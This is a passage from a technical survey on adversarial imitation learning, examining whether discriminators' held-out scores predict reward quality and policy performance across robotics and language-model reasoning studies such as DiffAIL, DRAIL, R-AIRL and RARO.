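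The policy also learns from a series of discriminators, not just the last one. Arora and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, their guarantee holds in every round of training even though each round reuses the same real data. A held-out test at the end of a run measures only the final discriminator, but an earlier one may have overfitted and misdirected the policy. This is another reason to score the held-out demonstrations at every saved checkpoint.

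## Whether held-out scores predict reward quality and policy performance

A held-out test measures how the discriminator scores expert demonstrations, but the policy learns from how the discriminator scores the policy's own attempts. A discriminator can therefore recognise every new demonstration and still reward the wrong attempts. In some published experiments, better held-out scores coincided with better rewards. In others, the policy did badly even though the discriminator it was trained on ranked behaviour fairly well.

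### Ranking the policy's own attempts

Suppose a robot is learning to walk, and with its current policy it falls, shuffles or takes a few proper steps, each a third of the time. Two discriminators, A and B, both score every training and held-out demonstration 0.9 but score the robot's attempts differently.

| Attempt | Score from A | GAIL reward from A | Score from B | GAIL reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
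| Proper steps | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Shuffling | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Falling | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Discriminators A and B have the same held-out pass rate, AUC and log loss, and neither has a generalisation gap, but the robot learns to walk when trained on A's rewards and to fall when trained on B's.

If a policy's behaviour never overlaps with the expert's, the optimal discriminator scores all of the policy's attempts 0, which gives the policy no guidance. Any useful ranking of those attempts comes from how the trained network generalises to behaviour between the policy's and the expert's. Expert demonstrations alone cannot test this generalisation. Researchers can test it with a fixed pool of non-expert trajectories whose true returns they know, by checking whether the discriminator's scores rise with those returns.

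The discriminator changes with the policy, so its ranking also has to be correct at the stage of training when it is used. At the end of ideal training, it scores everything the policy does at 0.5. Although that discriminator trained the first policy successfully, it would be useless for training a second one from scratch.

A discriminator's held-out error can fall without the policy improving. In Tucker and colleagues' experiments on the video game Catcher, compressing the images reduced the discriminator's errors on unseen expert play when datasets were small, but the policy played no better.

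### Surrogate and true returns in DiffAIL

Wang and colleagues tested reward quality by correlating the average return computed from the discriminator with the average true return, using three seeds. A Pearson correlation of 100% means that the two lie on a rising straight line, and −100% means a falling one. On the four tasks, the correlations were 97.1%, 98.8%, 99.1% and 99.6% for DiffAIL, and 97.0%, 54.1%, −89.0% and 92.1% for GAIL.

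DiffAIL also had higher held-out pass rates than GAIL, at 93% to 99% compared with 82% to 91%. It is harder to tell whether pass rate and return correlation agree from task to task, because the text of the DiffAIL paper lists the correlations without task names and its four tables each order the tasks differently. The next table gives the rank correlation between the two measures across the four tasks, assuming each order in turn.

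| Assumed order of the correlations | GAIL | DiffAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Walker2d | 0.6 | 0.0 |

For DiffAIL, the agreement is strong in three of the four orders and absent in the other, but its four return correlations differ by only 2.5 points. For GAIL, whether the agreement is positive or negative depends on the order. In every order, GAIL had a return correlation of −89% on a task where its discriminator passed at least 81.7% of unseen expert pairs. In two of the orders, that task is Walker2d, where GAIL had its best pass rate.

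A comparison of two methods on four tasks cannot show that better generalisation caused the better rewards. DiffAIL's discriminator differs from GAIL's in its architecture, the scale of its scores and possibly its regularisation, and any of these could have improved both generalisation and rewards. Wang and colleagues also do not report how many demonstrations they used in the correlation runs, so the discriminators in those runs may not be the ones they tested on held-out demonstrations.

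A negative correlation does not necessarily mean that the discriminator preferred bad behaviour. If the discriminator is optimal for the current policy, GAIL's average reward per step is

E_π[−log(1 − D*)] = log 2 − KL(d_π ‖ m), where m = (d_E + d_π)/2

The surrogate reward per step rises from 0, when the policy and the expert have nothing in common, to 0.69 when they match. But an untrained discriminator that scores everything at 0.5 also gives a reward of 0.69 per step. Wang and colleagues probably computed the correlation over the course of training. If so, the surrogate return could have fallen while the discriminator was learning, even as the policy improved. Memorisation late in training would produce the same pattern. Scoring a fixed set of trajectories with one frozen discriminator would avoid this ambiguity.

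A high correlation can also be misleading. GAIL's reward is always positive, and Wang and colleagues did not correct for this. A discriminator that has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5 gives a surrogate return of 0.69 times the episode length. On tasks where a fall ends the episode, longer episodes usually have higher true returns, so this discriminator could still show a strong correlation. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so episode length cannot explain a correlation there.

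### A balanced loss and poor play in KlaskTron-IL

In *KlaskTron-IL*, the policy drifted passively towards the centre of the board, even though the discriminator's 55–60% accuracy and 0.68 loss were what theory predicts when a policy has almost matched the expert. When the policy played against itself, its peg landed in its own goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for a behavioural cloning policy. It scored slightly more goals per episode than the cloned policy (0.116 compared with 0.102).

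The policy commanded its maximum speed of 1.0 metre per second on 99.65% of steps, while the expert's commands stayed within 0.2. A rule based only on action size would therefore have told them apart about 99.8% of the time. The discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, so it had missed this obvious difference, perhaps because the researchers froze it whenever it became too accurate on the policy's samples. Training a second, unrestrained classifier on the same data would have revealed the problem.

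The probe tested the discriminator separately from the policy by varying only the distance between peg and ball. The logit fell at every step as the distance grew. The expert's training reward had included a bonus for staying near the ball, so the discriminator had recovered part of the true reward from demonstrations alone.

However, the logit changed by only 0.09 over the whole range of distances, which would move GAIL's reward from 0.69 to 0.74 per step. A range this small is not always a problem, because many reinforcement learning implementations rescale rewards or the quantities computed from them. The small range matters if other features, such as the size of the action, move the reward more, and probing one feature cannot show whether they do.

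The researchers warn against using the probe to explain the poor play, because they cannot separate the effect of the narrow logit range from that of the mismatched action sizes. They also evaluated only one trained GAIL policy, so the spread in their results reflects variation between games rather than between training runs.

Another experiment in *KlaskTron-IL* found the same mismatch in behavioural cloning, which doesn't use a discriminator. The experiment used datasets of 80,000 to 5 million steps of expert play, with five seeds at each size. As the datasets grew, the share of variance in the expert's actions that the policy could predict on held-out expert states rose steadily from 0.44 to 0.67, but at every size the policy remained about 0.015 goals per episode worse than the expert. The held-out states came from the expert's games, whereas the policy's mistakes led it into different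 states in its own games.

### New starting positions and goals in DRAIL

Lai and colleagues tested their method, DRAIL, in situations that its demonstrations did not cover. In their FetchPush task, where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, they randomly varied the arm's starting state and the target's position by up to twice as much as when recording the demonstrations.

At the highest level, DRAIL's policy succeeded more than 95% of the time. Diffusion Policy, which imitates the expert's actions directly with a diffusion model, succeeded 79% of the time. DiffAIL averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 48 points, and failed completely on some seeds, although Lai and colleagues report trying many settings for it.

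These figures are policy success rates. A policy can succeed from a new starting position because the discriminator rewarded it correctly there, because the policy network generalises well, or because training with an imperfect reward was enough. Diffusion Policy came second without a discriminator, so good performance on this test does not require a discriminator that generalises.

The test also gives indirect evidence about the discriminator. Lai and colleagues plot success during training at each noise level, which suggests that the policies trained under the increased variation. If so, DRAIL's discriminator must have given usable rewards in at least some situations that the demonstrations lacked. The test does not measure whether the discriminator recognises new demonstrations recorded under the original conditions.

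When trained on about a tenth of the original 20,311 state-action pairs, DRAIL still succeeded on FetchPush more than 80% of the time, while the other adversarial methods fell below 50%. This could mean that DRAIL's discriminator overfits less, or that its smoother rewards are easier to learn from.

Two further measurements would isolate the discriminator. The first would compare its scores for new expert trajectories, recorded from the more varied starting positions, with its scores for failed attempts from the same positions. The second would freeze the discriminator and train a new policy on its reward, although the ideal final discriminator described earlier would fail this test.

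### Reasoning rewards from R-AIRL

Researchers have recently applied adversarial imitation to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question. The model is the policy, and experts' written solutions are the demonstrations. Many of these studies test the reward separately from the policy, which robotics research has rarely done.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduced R-AIRL, whose main change is to the discriminator's labels. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solutions that reach the same answer. The negative examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors. This removes most false negatives. Both classes also contain text from the expert and the policy, so the discriminator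 can't reliably infer a text's label from its source.

Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedReason) and questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). They tried three rewards, which scored a solution at its last token only, at every fifteenth token, or at every token. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the last-token reward gave a higher share of correct first answers on unseen questions than ordinary training on the expert's solutions, though some differences were small.

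They then used the reward to choose between answers. For each unseen question, the policy generated 16 solutions and the reward model picked one. Its choice beat a random one in 26 of 27 cases. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the school mathematics questions. The AUC measures how well the reward separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the calibration error is the average difference between the predicted and actual share of correct answers.

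| Tokens scored | AUC | Calibration error | Policy's accuracy | Gain from choosing among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 69.9% | 8.3% | 85.8% | 3.0 points |
| Every fifteenth | 70.1% | 7.5% | 78.8% | 3.7 points |
| Every one | 71.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 17.4 points |

The three reward models ranked solutions about equally well, but the accuracy of their policies differed by up to 47 points. The model with the highest AUC produced by far the worst policy, with accuracy well below the 70.1% from ordinary training. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes and makes the reward noisier during training.

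Their other results also give no support to choosing a training reward by its AUC alone. The reward version with the highest AUC produced the most accurate policy in only two or three of the nine combinations (two of their tables are inconsistent about one policy), and picking at random would be right in three. The version with the lowest calibration error produced the best policy in four. The comparison is imperfect, because each AUC comes from a different policy's solutions and several of the policies were almost equally accurate.

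In one experiment by Fanconi and colleagues, better ranking did go with a better policy. Using a smaller model on the mathematics questions, they compared their answer-based labels with labels that did not use agreement with the expert's answer. The answer-based labels raised the AUC from 62% to 77% and the policy's accuracy from 31% to 56%, although calibration error also rose, from 8% to 22%. The improvement probably comes partly from the extra information in the labels. In mathematics, any answer that matches a correct expert's is also correct, so the discriminator in effect has an answer key for the training questions.

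Transfer to a new policy provides the strongest evidence that the reward works apart from its own policy. Fanconi and colleagues used reward models trained with two other language models, on all three datasets, to choose among solutions from a Qwen2.5-7B policy that had never trained against them. All 18 combinations beat random choice, by up to 13 points, but random choice is a weak baseline. When the candidates came from a policy given ordinary training on the mathematics questions, choosing the most common of 16 answers improved accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 8.3 to 11.3 for the reward models. Combining the two methods improved it by up to 16.4 points.

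Another experiment changed one number or operator in correct solutions and checked whether the reward dropped at the error. In up to 86.1% of cases, about 30 percentage points above chance, the largest drop was within seven tokens of the altered number or operator. The discriminator's negative training examples contained similar errors, so this result may not carry over to other kinds of mistake.

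None of these measurements compares the discriminator's scores on training demonstrations with its scores on new expert solutions, so they do not show how much it memorised. Fanconi and colleagues caution that accuracy near 50% is a good sign only if the policy's answers are also improving. Under their labels, the discriminator would still have faulty copies of expert solutions to detect even if the policy were perfect, so there is no theoretical reason for its accuracy to end at 50%.

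### Comparing pairs of answers in RARO

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method whose discriminator is a critic that compares the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question. The critic writes out its reasoning, then picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, while the policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The tie gives the critic a stable option when the policy's answer is as good as the expert's, whereas an ordinary discriminator would have to guess.

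Cai and colleagues tested the policies on 1,024 unseen number puzzles, 635 mathematics problems and 256 requests for poems. GPT-5 judged whether each poem was better than the expert's. For the puzzles and mathematics problems, they also trained a policy with an automatic answer checker. They also used RARO's critic to run a knockout tournament between several answers from the same policy.

| Task (model size) | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Trained with a checker | RARO with tournament |
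|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 75.0% |
| Mathematics (7 billion) | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 68.4% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | not applicable | 25.0% |

The tournament is a harder task for the critic than training. During training, one of the two answers is always the expert's, so on a mathematics problem the critic can check whether the policy's answer matches the expert's. In the tournament, both answers come from the policy. The gains on the puzzles and the mathematics problems show that the critic could often choose the better answer without an expert's answer for comparison.

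The tournament does not fully separate the critic from the policy, because one language model plays both roles. Training that makes the model better at solving problems may also make it a better judge. Under the same tournament settings, a model trained on the expert's answers with added explanations improved from 48.6% to 58.4% on mathematics, almost as much as RARO did. If that model judged its own answers, much of RARO's gain may come from a general ability to check solutions rather than from adversarial training.

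On poetry, the tournament did not raise the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate. Cai and colleagues report that the policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated during this training, and that the critic may prefer very different answers at different times. A held-out score from a single checkpoint would be a poor summary of such a critic. Cai and colleagues report how well the policy and the tournament did on unseen questions, but not how often the critic correctly identified an unseen expert answer.

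Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also reuse a discriminator's reward to select answers in *AIRL-S*. They report that it beats reward models trained on labelled reasoning steps, even when the solutions come from other language models. The method does not learn from demonstrations alone, because its reference solutions all reached the correct answer and the policy receives a separate reward for correct answers.

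Their reward also depends on the policy because it is defined as *f* − log π, where *f* is a learned score for a reasoning step and π is the probability that the policy would write that step. If two steps have the same *f* but probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the less likely step gets a reward 2.3 higher. A researcher could test *f*, but not the full reward, separately from the policy.
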